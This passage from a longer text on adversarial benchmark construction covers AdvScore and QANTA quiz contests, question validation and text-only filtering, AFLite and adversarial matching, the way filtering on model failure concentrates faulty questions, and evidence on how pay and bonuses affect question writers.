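When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The chance rises with skill, and discriminability (*γ*) determines how quickly. If *γ* is 1, someone whose skill is one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone one point below has a 27% chance. If *γ* is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. If *γ* is 0, everyone has a 50% chance, so the question provides no information about skill.

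The software estimates each player's skill and each question's difficulty and discriminability from a record of who answered which questions correctly. It searches for the values that best explain that record. A question's estimated discriminability is high when strong players usually get it right and weak players usually get it wrong, and low when success has little to do with skill.

Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?" The answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, so a knowledgeable person may be marked wrong for picking the one the writer didn't have in mind, and the question should get a low discriminability. "Who founded Tbilisi?" might have the same success rate, but it should get a high discriminability because people who know more history should do better on it.

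The method has trouble with questions that everybody gets wrong. A question with an incorrect reference answer may look extremely difficult, because skilled people fail it along with everyone else. More elaborate versions add a term for questions that can't be answered, but Sung and colleagues left that for later work.

### From answers to a score

AdvScore, the measure that Sung and colleagues built on this method, is high when skilled people do better than skilled models. For each question, the formula is

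AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

The margin *μ* is the predicted chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the predicted chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average among people or among models, respectively. A positive margin means that people have the advantage.

The discount *δ* is meant to penalize ambiguous questions. It measures how much the predicted chances vary among the best people, those at least one standard deviation above the average. The bonus *κ* rewards discriminability. Sung and colleagues calculate it from the total information a question provides across all levels of skill. For this model that total is *γ*, so *κ* = 1 − *e*^(−*γ*). The bonus is 0 when *γ* is 0, about 0.63 when *γ* is 1, and close to 1 when *γ* is large.

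For the text-only AdvQA dataset of Sung and colleagues, the average margin is 0.17, the average discount term 0.08 and the average bonus 0.93. Putting these into the formula gives

0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93 ≈ 0.30.

The reported score is 0.31. The gap could be due to rounding or to the researchers scoring each question before averaging. Bamboogle, a set of trivia questions that take two steps to answer, scores −0.21 because models did better on it than people did.

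A prize based on AdvScore encourages very different questions than a prize for making models fail does. The next table uses made-up results for three questions, all with *δ* at 0.05 and *κ* at 0.9.

| Question | Skilled people correct | Skilled models correct | Models' failure rate | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, but tricky for models | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Obscure | 20% | 5% | 95% | 0.27 |
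| Wrong reference answer | 3% | 3% | 97% | 0 |

A contest that rewarded only model failures would rank these questions in the opposite order. AdvScore gives no credit to the question with the wrong answer, because people and models "fail" it equally. This would have helped protect HLE from wrong answers, but its questions are so specialized that it would have been very hard to find several skilled people to answer each one.

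The discount for ambiguity offers limited protection against ambiguous questions. The term *δ* cannot exceed 0.5, so it can reduce a score by at most a third, while the discriminability bonus can nearly double it. In the four datasets that Sung and colleagues compared, the average values of *δ* would have reduced a score by between 1% and 10%.

The discount can also be larger for a well-written question than for an ambiguous one. It depends on how much the experts' chances of answering correctly differ, and the fitted model predicts those chances from each expert's skill. If a question is completely ambiguous and has a discriminability of 0, the model predicts a 50% chance for every expert, so there is no discount. The question still gets a score of 0, but only because its margin is 0. A well-written question whose difficulty is near the experts' own level can get a larger discount because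 it separates good experts from very good ones.

An ambiguous question can still earn a positive score in AdvQA (Sung and colleagues). One question asks for the color of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, and the reference answer is orange. The researchers acknowledge that the question is ambiguous because the painted sky has several colors. But 67% of people gave the expected answer and only 8% of models did, so the question received a positive score.

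### Five writers and three prizes

Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to award prizes in a writing contest in the spring of 2023. They had found that crowdworkers often produced ambiguous questions, so they recruited five experienced trivia writers. The writer with the highest-scoring set of questions won $500, second place won $250 and third place won $100. With three prizes for five writers, the risk of winning nothing was lower than in HLE.

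The interface resembled the one for *Trick Me If You Can* and showed several models' answers and the Wikipedia passages they had retrieved. Writers had to cover ten categories, including art, science, sports and lifestyle, so nobody could base a whole entry on one model weakness in one subject.

The writers produced 399 questions. An expert editor revised and filtered them, and eight teams of trivia experts then played matches against computer systems. Players could flag a question as ambiguous or unnatural, and the researchers removed some questions based on those comments. In the end, 182 questions remained. The researchers also collected answers from 165 crowdworkers.

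The writers knew that AdvScore would decide the prizes, but they couldn't see it while they worked because it can't be calculated until people and models have answered the questions. The live models, which included DistilBERT and T5, were also much weaker than GPT-4, one of the ten models used in the published scores. A writer could therefore fool every live model and still get a poor score. Attenberg and colleagues' *Beat the Machine* had dealt with slow feedback by awarding provisional points right away, but that is harder when the final score depends on dozens of other people.

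The scores for single questions are also uncertain. The project collected 1,839 human answers for 182 questions, or about ten per question, and had to estimate both difficulty and discriminability from those and the models' answers. Averaging over a writer's whole set makes the ranking more reliable, but with only five writers, chance errors in a few questions' scores could still decide who won $500 and who won $250.

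Compared with the other three text-only datasets in the study, AdvQA (Sung and colleagues) did well:

| Dataset | Margin *μ* | Discount term *δ* | Bonus *κ* | Reported AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (Sung and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos and colleagues) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
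| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The researchers suggest that the way they created AdvQA contributed to this result. It may have, but the comparison can't show whether the prizes helped, because the datasets had different writers, editors, instructions and live models. Crowdworkers supplied Bamboogle's human answers, while trivia teams supplied many of AdvQA's, and better players widen the margin by raising the human score. AdvQA was also newer, and scores tend to fall as models improve.

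Sung and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the prizes by giving some writers the AdvScore prizes and others a flat payment, with the same interface and editor for both groups. Five writers would have been too few for that comparison. The contest shows that organizers can base prizes on people's answers, but not that doing so leads to better questions.

### QANTA adds images

Quiz contests between people and computers have continued under the name QANTA. The 2023 contest by Sung and colleagues set human teams against computer systems. In 2025, QANTA introduced a format in which people and AI systems collaborate, and it planned to add images in 2026. Clues could include photographs, artworks, maps and scientific figures. QANTA asked writers for questions that are hard for AI but that experts can solve by combining the image and text.

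QANTA also changed how it paid writers, offering $5 for every accepted question in 2026, plus awards for standout questions and sets. This combination of basic payment and awards is closer to HLE's rewards than to those of the 2023 contest. The basic payment depends on an editor's decision, which comes much sooner than a score based on how people and models answer.

QANTA's fee of $5 per question is close to what the earlier contest spent on writers' prizes, which totaled $850, or $4.67 for each of the 182 surviving questions. HLE's prize pool came to $200 per public question. If a QANTA question took 40 minutes, the time Romero Diaz and colleagues needed for each text question that fooled their model, the writer would earn $7.50 an hour. The real rate could be lower, because a Quizbowl question has several clues and finding a suitable image takes more time. The fee seems more like a token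 of appreciation for people who enjoy writing trivia than a wage.

Quizbowl matches can also provide more information than an ordinary test. Because either side can interrupt a question partway through, the organizers can see how many clues each side needed as well as whether its answer was right. If experts answered soon after an image appeared and the models answered only after the text that followed, that would be good evidence that the image was difficult for them.

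QANTA scheduled an in-person tournament for June 27, 2026, an online one for the next day, and a workshop in Seoul in July. The contest page gives these plans but no results, so it is unclear whether the tournaments took place as planned, how many image questions the editors accepted, or how well people and models answered them.

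## Checking and filtering the questions

Organizers check the questions before publishing them because a writer's mistake can look like a model's failure. Each kind of check catches different faults.

### What each check catches

The most informative check is to have other people answer the question without seeing the writer's answer or the model's. If the writer miscounted the drawings on a cat's tie, for example, most of them will disagree with the writer's count, and the organizers can correct the answer or drop the question. If their answers vary widely, the question may have several defensible answers, or it may be sound but very hard. The check therefore works best on questions that ordinary people can answer.

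People who are required to type an answer will often guess. If a question asks for the color of an umbrella in a picture without one, several people might guess black, and their matching guesses would look like real agreement. An "unanswerable" box lets them mark the question as unanswerable instead. In AdVQA, people ticked this box often enough to show that validators had let bad questions through.

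In a validity vote, people judge whether the question is clear and about the image. This catches questions like "What is the person doing?" when the picture shows a crowd. It is less effective at catching wrong answers, because a validator who sees a plausible number may accept it without counting. Validators should therefore answer the question themselves before they see anyone else's answer. AdVQA put the votes first, which is cheaper but leaves this more sensitive check until last.

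Expert review is for questions that most people can't answer. It catches factual mistakes, but only if the expert has time to work out the solution. HLE's reviewers had a few minutes per question, and later auditors disputed between 15% and 29% of the answers they examined.

Strict review can eliminate most of a collection. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Each question needed approval in three independent rounds. Reviewers could pass a question, drop it or send it back for revision, and revised questions started again from the first round. Of 3,466 questions, 1,164 survived the first round, 559 the second and 522 the third. Most questions rejected early either had a plainly visible answer, which broke the project's rules, or had no clearly agreed answer.

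The third round removed only 7% of the questions that reached it, so reviewers had probably found most of the faults they could see in the first two rounds. Twenty people then answered the remaining questions and got 93.1% right. Rejecting a reference answer would count as a human error, so people probably reject no more than about 7% of the reference answers.

### Questions that models answer without the image

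A good question about an image should require the image, which researchers can test directly by removing it. For *MMBench* (2023), researchers gave three language models only the text of each question. If all three answered correctly, a person reviewed the question and removed it if it was unsuitable.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with images. They gave four language models only the text of each question, ten times each, and required an answer even when a model noted that the picture was missing. They dropped a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times. Repeating the test makes it less likely that a question is dropped because of a lucky guess, but doesn't help if a model makes the same lucky guess every time. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions,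 and experts removed 70 of those because they had no clear connection to their images.

The filter alone didn't make the benchmark much harder. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation questions and 64.7% on those left after filtering. Its score fell further, to 54.0%, when Yue and colleagues raised the number of answer choices from four to as many as ten.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, which was built using this kind of filter and a manual review of every question. Its 1,500 questions came from six existing datasets. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reported that a language model could answer more than half the questions in one of these datasets, ScienceQA, without the pictures.

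These filters depended on the language models available at the time. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three newer models on MMMU-Pro without the images, and each got between 772 and 858 of the 1,730 questions right. After they removed every question that at least one model got right, 428 were left.

That rule also throws out many good questions. The test used four answer choices, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If three models guess independently, at least one is right on 58% of questions. Even if every question had needed its image, the rule would have kept only about 730, or about 1,300 if the models had always made the same guess. It kept 428, so MMMU-Pro contains many questions that models can answer from the text, but fewer than the loss of three quarters of the set suggests.

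Other recent tests show how much text reliance varies:

| Questions | Models | Correct with the image | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, tested by Asadi and colleagues | Three leading models | 68–81% | 45–50% |
| *HumanVQA* (2026) | All models tested | 57–94% | 49–60% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) | Average of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% |

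The low score in the last row is probably due largely to the format, since models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The subject also matters. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one domain and by 77 in another. An organizer who looks only at the overall score could miss a category of questions that don't need their pictures.

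In *Science Edge Evaluation*, models pointed out that the image was missing in only 9.2% of their answers, so waiting for them to do so isn't enough. The instructions also affect how well a model answers without the image. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked for its best guess than when they sent the same question as if an image were attached. A test that asks for a guess may therefore miss questions that models can answer from the text.

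Removing the image shows which questions a model can already answer without it, but not which ones it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by splitting a benchmark into five parts, training a language model on the text and answers of four, and testing it on the fifth. It repeats this with each part as the test set, so that every question is tested.

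On VSI-Bench, whose questions about videos follow fixed templates, training raised the model's score by 17.9 percentage points. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2", a pattern that Meta AI had hoped a live model would prevent. On MMMU, training hardly raised the score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, apparently from general knowledge. An organizer can fix the counting questions by balancing their answers, but has to replace a question that tests only biology.

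A question about an umbrella that isn't in the image will pass the text-only test, so passing doesn't show that the image contains the answer. *MemLens* (2026) therefore uses two automatic judges. One rejects questions that it can answer from the text alone, and the other checks that the image and the question together are enough to determine the answer.

### Automatic filters

AFLite is a more general way to remove easy items from a finished dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it as follows:

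1. Train a model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random into a training group and a test group. Train a simple classifier on the first group and have it predict the answers in the second. Do this many times with new splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its test predictions that were right. An item that classifiers predicted correctly in 19 of 20 tests scores 0.95.
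4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores are above a chosen cutoff.
5. Repeat from step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few items are above the cutoff or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

The repetition matters because removing one group of items changes the patterns among the rest. On SNLI, a text-only dataset for natural language inference, the best model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. Removing the same number of items in a single pass lowered it only to 72.1%. AFLite also reduced people's accuracy, from 88.1% to 77.8%. When Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, the best model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

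Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to questions about images and videos by giving the classifiers only the text. Their version therefore targets questions that can be answered without the image or video, while ordinary AFLite also removes questions that are easy to answer by looking at it.

The researchers compared their filtering method with random removal, a control that few projects in this field include. After they cut 54% of VSI-Bench, the gap between one trained model's scores with and without the videos was 14.1 to 14.7 points, depending on the settings. After random cuts of the same size, the gap was about 12.3 points. Filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each question type did better still, with a gap of 16.7 points.

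Adversarial matching changes the wrong answer choices instead of removing questions. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) used it to build Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about movie scenes. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and the right answers. Software then reused each right answer three times as a wrong choice for other questions. Each answer is right in one of its four appearances, so a model gains nothing by learning which answers tend to be right.

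The software has to find choices that fit the question without also being correct. It scores answer *j* as a wrong choice for question *i* by

log(relevance of answer *j* to question *i*) + *λ* log(1 − similarity of answer *j* to the right answer).

Suppose the question is why a man in a diner is pointing at a woman, and the right answer is that he is telling the waiter she ordered the pancakes. With made-up values and *λ* set to 1, three candidates score as follows:

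| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is showing the waiter whose breakfast it is | 0.60 | 0.90 | −2.81 |
| He is accusing her of taking his wallet | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.02 |
| The train has already left | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 |

The accusation is selected as a wrong choice because it is plausible but means something different from the right answer. A larger *λ* makes it less likely that a wrong choice is accidentally correct, but it also makes the wrong choices easier to spot. The researchers had crowdworkers try several settings and chose one at which people scored above 90%.

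A language model that saw only the answer choices got 27.7% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it also saw the question, but not the picture, it got 53.9% right. The matching had removed most of the clues in the answers, but the right answer still tended to fit its question better than answers borrowed from other questions did.

AFLite can only choose among questions that people have already written, and adversarial matching leaves the questions unchanged. Unlike a live model, neither method helps a writer discover, for example, that a model can't count the drawings on a tie. But a writer who never sees the filter's result can't learn which tricks beat it or falsely claim a success. That advantage disappears if the organizers pay for each question that survives the filter.

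### Why filtering on failure concentrates faulty questions

Filtering with AFLite, like using a live model, raises the share of faulty questions because it keeps only the questions that a model gets wrong. The effect grows as models improve, and a short formula gives its size.

Suppose a share *e* of the submitted questions is faulty. Models miss faulty questions at rate *r* and sound ones at rate *f*. Of all the questions, a share *er* is faulty and missed, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* is sound and missed. If the organizers keep only the missed questions, the faulty share becomes

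*er* / (*er* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Keeping only the questions that models miss can raise the share that are faulty. If 5% of the questions are faulty and models miss 95% of those, the faulty share after filtering is 9% when models also miss half of the sound questions, and 50% when they miss only 5% of the sound ones. If validators then catch 80% of the faulty questions, the 50% falls to about 17%, which is still more than three times the original 5%.

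The formula also applies to the text-only test. If language models answer half of the sound questions without the image, dropping those questions raises the faulty share from 5% to 9%. Dropping them can be worthwhile, but the higher faulty share is a reason to check reference answers after the test as well as before it.

The best evidence for this effect comes from text-only work. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 models on two datasets in which five people had labeled each test item. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the labelers agreed about the items that remained. They agreed strongly about the items removed in the first round.

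Low agreement doesn't prove that an item is faulty. Phang and colleagues point out that the surviving items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and that they can't tell which from their data. Any of these could also explain the drop in human accuracy that Le Bras and colleagues found on SNLI.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write four versions of a question for each of 540 images, and people then checked the reference answers. The reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers on the version that proved hardest for every model tested, and between 12% and 22% on the other three.

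The hardest version was the only one that the AI model had written from the image alone, with no existing question to start from, which could explain both the difficulty and the errors. Singla and colleagues didn't select questions by model failure either, so their results don't test the formula. The results do show that a low score can be a sign of bad answers, even when models need the image. The six smaller models they tested without the images got only 1% to 9% right.

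Organizers can avoid the problem by not choosing questions based on whether models fail them. Guo and colleagues did not require any model to get a question wrong for it to pass review, yet the best model still scored almost 40 points below people. This approach depends on finding a kind of question that models are generally bad at, because on an easier task most of the questions would be too easy to be useful.

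### One failure, most or all

When organizers test each question on several models, they have to decide how many must fail for the question to pass the filter. WorldBench required only one model to fail, while HLE required all of them to fail on short-answer questions. The next table applies the formula to four models that each miss 20% of sound questions and 95% of faulty ones. It assumes that 5% of submitted questions are faulty and that the models fail independently.

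| Rule | Questions kept per 1,000 | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model fails | 611 | 8% |
| At least three fail | 75 | 66% |
| All four fail | 42 | 96% |

Real models' failures aren't independent. If all four models failed on exactly the same questions, each rule would keep the same set, and 20% of it would be faulty. Actual collections probably fall between these two cases. A stricter rule makes a question more likely to challenge a new model, but it leaves a larger share of faulty questions for the validators to find.

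ZeroBench, a set of 100 image questions that Roberts and colleagues published in 2025, is an extreme example of an all-fail benchmark, because every model in their evaluation scored zero. This leaves plenty of room for progress, but the scores can't show which model is best. They also can't show which questions are sound, since a model that reads a picture correctly still gets no credit if the reference answer is wrong. Scores start to provide evidence only when some model gives the same answer as the writer.

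*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 text-only, research-level questions in spring 2026, most of them during a three-day workshop in Leipzig. Five leading models tried each question once, and the writer could submit it only if at least two of them failed.

Keeping only the questions that every model failed would have left just 41 of the 100, most of them sound. Further runs, with more attempts in May and June and with newer models in September, reduced the number of questions that no model had ever answered correctly from 41 to 16, then to 2 and finally to 1. The later runs also gave some models web search and the ability to run code, so better reasoning doesn't account for all of the change.

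The Leipzig results also show how much a single attempt depends on luck. When GPT-5.5 tried every question 20 times, it always solved 27, never solved 25, and solved the other 48 on some attempts. Only repeated runs, like those Yue and colleagues used in their text-only test, can distinguish questions that the model sometimes solves from ones it never solves.

### Mistakes that writers found themselves

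The Leipzig writers could read the models' replies, and many changed their questions as a result. Some also changed their answers. They did this even when a question had already met the failure rule, so they weren't just trying to get it accepted. Once a question met the rule, its writer also had to write out a full solution, which in several cases revealed a mistake in the original answer.

The writers could all see one another's questions, solutions and model replies, and their discussions later led to more corrections. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revisions, most of them minor, and the removal of three questions. During the later model runs, writers corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

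Stump and colleagues also cite a larger review of FrontierMath, another text-only mathematics benchmark. Its organizers, Epoch AI, found errors in 42% of 350 problems after an AI-assisted check.

The Leipzig writers were unpaid, so they had little to lose by admitting a mistake. A writer promised a bonus for fooling the model would lose it by admitting the mistake, because the reply that reveals the mistake is the same one that would have earned the bonus. But the workshop had no paid group for comparison, and the writers, as professional mathematicians, might have corrected their answers whatever the incentives.

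Organizers of image collections could easily copy the procedure. The writing interface would need to show the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and ask the writer to explain where in the picture the right answer is. If several models agree on an answer different from the writer's, the writer should look again before claiming to have fooled the model. Models can all make the same mistake, so their agreement shouldn't automatically overrule the writer.

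### Stronger models require stricter checks

Under the formula, validators who reject no sound questions must catch a share 1 − *f*/*r* of the faulty ones to bring the faulty share back to its original level. The next table shows how quickly that requirement rises as models improve, again assuming that 5% of submitted questions are faulty and that models miss 95% of those.

| Sound questions that models miss | Faulty share after filtering | After validators catch 80% | Catch rate needed to get back to 5% | Validators needed |
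|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 2% | 47% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 79% | 2 |
| 5% | 50% | 17% | 95% | 4 |
| 2% | 71% | 33% | 98% | 5 |

The last column depends on three further assumptions: each validator passes 40% of faulty questions and 90% of sound ones, validators judge independently, and a question survives only if all of them pass it.

If a team keeps the same validation procedure from year to year while models improve, a larger share of its published questions will therefore be faulty each time, even if its writers and validators are as careful as before. Validators who catch 80% of faulty questions leave 2% of the benchmark faulty when the questions are written to fool a weak model, but a third of it when they are written to fool a very strong one.

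Stricter checks also reject more sound questions. Four validators who each wrongly reject one sound question in ten will together reject about a third of them. To end up with 1,000 sound questions, the organizers would need about 2,300 submissions if models miss half of the sound ones, and about 32,000 if models miss only 5%. Most of the extra cost goes to writing, because the filter discards the great majority of submissions before a validator sees them.

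Additional validators help only if they notice different things. If everyone overlooks the same small object in the background, a fifth validator won't catch the mistake. The organizers would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as having someone answer the question using a magnified image, without seeing the reference answer.

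## What comparisons of incentive schemes have found

Checking questions is expensive, and the cost rises as models improve. Organizers could save much of this money if the right reward led writers to submit fewer faulty questions. Testing whether a reward does this requires comparing it with another while keeping everything else the same.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To test whether a bonus for each validated success produces better questions than an hourly wage, an organizer should assign writers to the two schemes at random, because people who choose to work for a bonus may differ from people who prefer a wage. Both groups should write about the same images, try to fool the same model, and have the same instructions, interface and limit on tries. Average hourly earnings should also match, or the test can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of higher pay. Validators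 shouldn't know which group wrote a question.

Writers on a bonus might submit more sound questions as well as more faulty ones, so the faulty share alone could be misleading. The number of sound questions per hour of paid work would be a useful second measure. The organizer should also record how many writers quit each group, and test the questions on models that no writer worked with. A third group, with a live model but no bonus for fooling it, would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the money.

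Such a test looks feasible. Suppose 15% of claimed successes are faulty under one scheme and 10% under the other. The organizer would need about 680 claimed successes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, if every question were independent. But questions by the same writer are correlated, because a careless writer makes many mistakes. With 20 questions per writer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 2,000 claimed successes from 100 writers in each group. Writers claimed about 33,000 successes in the first AdVQA collection, so Sheng and colleagues could have run the test with about an eighth of them.

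They gave every writer the same bonus rule rather than comparing several. Li et al., Yin et al. and Yadav et al. didn't compare rewards for their image questions either, and *WinoGAViL* left the effect of its bonus to future work. The closest evidence comes from text-only question writing and from other kinds of paid work.

### Randomized studies of question writing

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write text-only questions either against a live model or without one. They then trained models on each group's questions and tested them on other datasets. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but they did worse on a varied collection of datasets from outside the training domain.

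Writers were randomly assigned to one kind of question or the other, so the difference very probably comes from how the questions were written. But the group without a model couldn't earn the 15-cent bonus for fooling one, so the study can't separate the effect of the live model from the effect of the bonus. The text-only experiment by Bartolo and colleagues has the same limitation.

Training results are also only an indirect measure of benchmark quality, because a set of questions can be poor training material and still be a good test. The result does fit Sam Bowman's worry that adversarial questions drift away from the task they should represent, since training on them mostly improved performance on other adversarial questions. But the training results alone don't show whether the adversarial questions covered a narrower range of skills or contained more mistakes, and an organizer would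 respond very differently to those two problems.

The second study, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), describes a randomized trial in which crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions, again text only, under one of four procedures. One was a baseline. Another asked writers to explain their examples, which by itself didn't make the questions harder. In the most successful procedure, the organizers trained writers first and then collected questions in rounds. Experts judged the questions after each round, and the organizers used those judgments to send feedback and decide who qualified to continue. The procedure wasn't effective when other crowdworkers judged the questions instead.

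The researchers measured difficulty partly by the gap between human and model accuracy on questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed. Requiring unanimous agreement removes many of the faulty questions that could make a model seem less accurate than it is. On average, the gap was twice as large with expert feedback as with the baseline.

Access to future work is an incentive, and for a regular crowdworker it may be worth more than a bonus of a few cents. But the successful procedure also included training, feedback and the removal of weak writers, so the questions may have improved because the remaining writers tried harder, because they learned something, or because the others had left. The comparison between expert and crowd judgments is more informative. Both versions offered feedback and a chance to qualify, but only the one with expert judgments helped, so the quality of the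 judging seems to matter a great deal. This is a reason for caution about schemes like AdVQA's, whose bonus depended on the opinions of two or three crowdworkers, although judging whether a question is valid may be easier than judging whether its writer is good.

### A reward for being original

A bonus for fooling the model also gives writers a reason to repeat whatever trick worked last time, so an organizer might try paying for originality. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested such a reward in two randomized studies of creative writing, neither of which involved images or a model to fool.

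In the first study, 200 people each wrote a short story. In the second, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the people in each study had an AI assistant, which they had to consult at least once. Within each half, people were randomly assigned to a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

Jo and Raghavan measured variety with seven language models that turn a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. For each model, they averaged how close each text was to the others in its group. Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus produced more varied camera pitches on six of the seven measures. Most of the differences between their stories were in the same direction, but could have been due to chance. Among people writing alone, the bonus made little difference to the stories, and a statistically clear difference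 to the pitches on only three measures.

The bonus seems to have changed how much people copied from the assistant. The researchers checked which short word sequences in each camera pitch came from the assistant's suggestions. In the median pitch, 87% of the sequences came from the assistant when the bonus rewarded technical quality, and 67% when it rewarded originality.

An AI judge that applied the same rubric to every text rated the originality group's writing slightly lower on technical quality. Lower quality doesn't explain all the extra variety. When Jo and Raghavan compared only camera pitches with the same quality score, for scores from 5 to 8 out of 8, the originality group's pitches still differed more from one another.

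In the story study, people in the originality group read that they were competing against thousands of entries and had to stand out. People in the technical-quality group read that they were starting a writing class and wanted an A. In both studies, only the top quarter could win an originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the technical-quality bonus. Jo and Raghavan acknowledge that they compared two whole reward systems, so the competition may have mattered as much as the criterion.

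For question writing, the most useful finding is that a reward can change how much people rely on an assistant like the one WorldBench's writers had. But a small loss of technical quality does more harm in a question than in an advertisement, because a slightly ambiguous question can have two right answers. Asking something odd may also be the easiest way to be original about a photograph. An organizer who tries an originality bonus should probably pay it only for questions that have already passed validation.

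### Whether more money buys better work

The simplest change is to pay everyone more. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). In one experiment, workers put traffic-camera images in chronological order for different rates of pay. Better-paid workers did more work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay apparently didn't feel generous to them.

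Mason and Watts found that the payment rule mattered more than the amount. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, workers paid per completed puzzle did better work for less money than workers paid per word found. AdVQA's task ended after one success, which is a little like paying per completed puzzle. The comparison is loose because anyone can check that a word is in a puzzle, while AdVQA's writers decided for themselves when the model had failed.

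In later experiments, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*) offered Mechanical Turk workers bonuses for good results. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks but not on others. They worked when extra effort could produce a better result, and when the bonus was large enough for workers to notice.

When someone writes a question about an image, effort makes the reference answer more accurate, since a writer who enlarges the picture and counts the drawings on a tie twice will make fewer mistakes. Finding a question that fools a strong model depends partly on luck, even for specialists. A bonus might therefore improve the accuracy of the answers more than the cleverness of the questions. If so, organizers who pay only for fooling the model are rewarding the part of the work that responds less to payment.

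### The crowding-out argument

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, raise a more basic objection to paying for quality, arguing that external rewards can crowd out people's own reasons for doing a task well. Someone who starts out mildly interested in the work comes to see it as something done for money. Interest fades and quality falls, so the organizer raises the pay and tightens the controls. The work then feels even less like a choice, and people look for the fastest way through it.

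The main experiment behind their argument is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked to draw. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got nothing. Afterward, the children who had expected a reward spent less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their pictures slightly lower.

Santy and colleagues add that Wikipedia and Reddit get valuable contributions from unpaid users, while some paid crowdworkers now use language models to do their tasks. This would be especially damaging in adversarial question writing, because the organizer would be paying people for questions that a model wrote.

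Santy and colleagues recommend using pay sparingly and creating settings that people want to take part in, such as games. When contributors deserve money, they suggest giving it afterward without promising it in advance, so that people don't work with the payment in mind. This would suit hobbyists better than people who need to know how much they will earn for an hour of work.

The paper presents an argument but no new experiment, and some of its evidence applies poorly to question writing. The children in the 1973 study loved drawing before anyone offered them a reward. Few people would question a model about photographs without pay, so most crowdworkers have less enjoyment to lose. The clearest harm in the study also appeared after the rewards stopped, which matters little to an organizer who will pay until the collection is finished. The argument applies better to Quizbowl writers or the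 mathematicians in Leipzig, who do this kind of work by choice.

Comparing Wikipedia with Mechanical Turk doesn't isolate the effect of pay either, because the people, tasks and communities all differ. The comparison also leaves out volunteer sites that failed. Santy and colleagues cite the text-only game behind CommonsenseQA 2.0 as a case where game elements improved both participation and quality. But Talmor and colleagues also paid the game's players and never ran it without points.

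Some of the bonuses that Ho and colleagues tested improved the work, which is evidence against the strongest version of crowding out. Points and leaderboards didn't measurably reduce interest among the painting taggers that Mekler and colleagues studied, though those taggers weren't working for money.

Some evidence does point the other way, since the WinoGAViL player who wrote "performance" cues for the bonus behaved much as Santy and colleagues describe. But the bonus rule may just have been easy to exploit. A rule that paid for interesting cues might have kept the same player's effort and directed it toward writing better ones.

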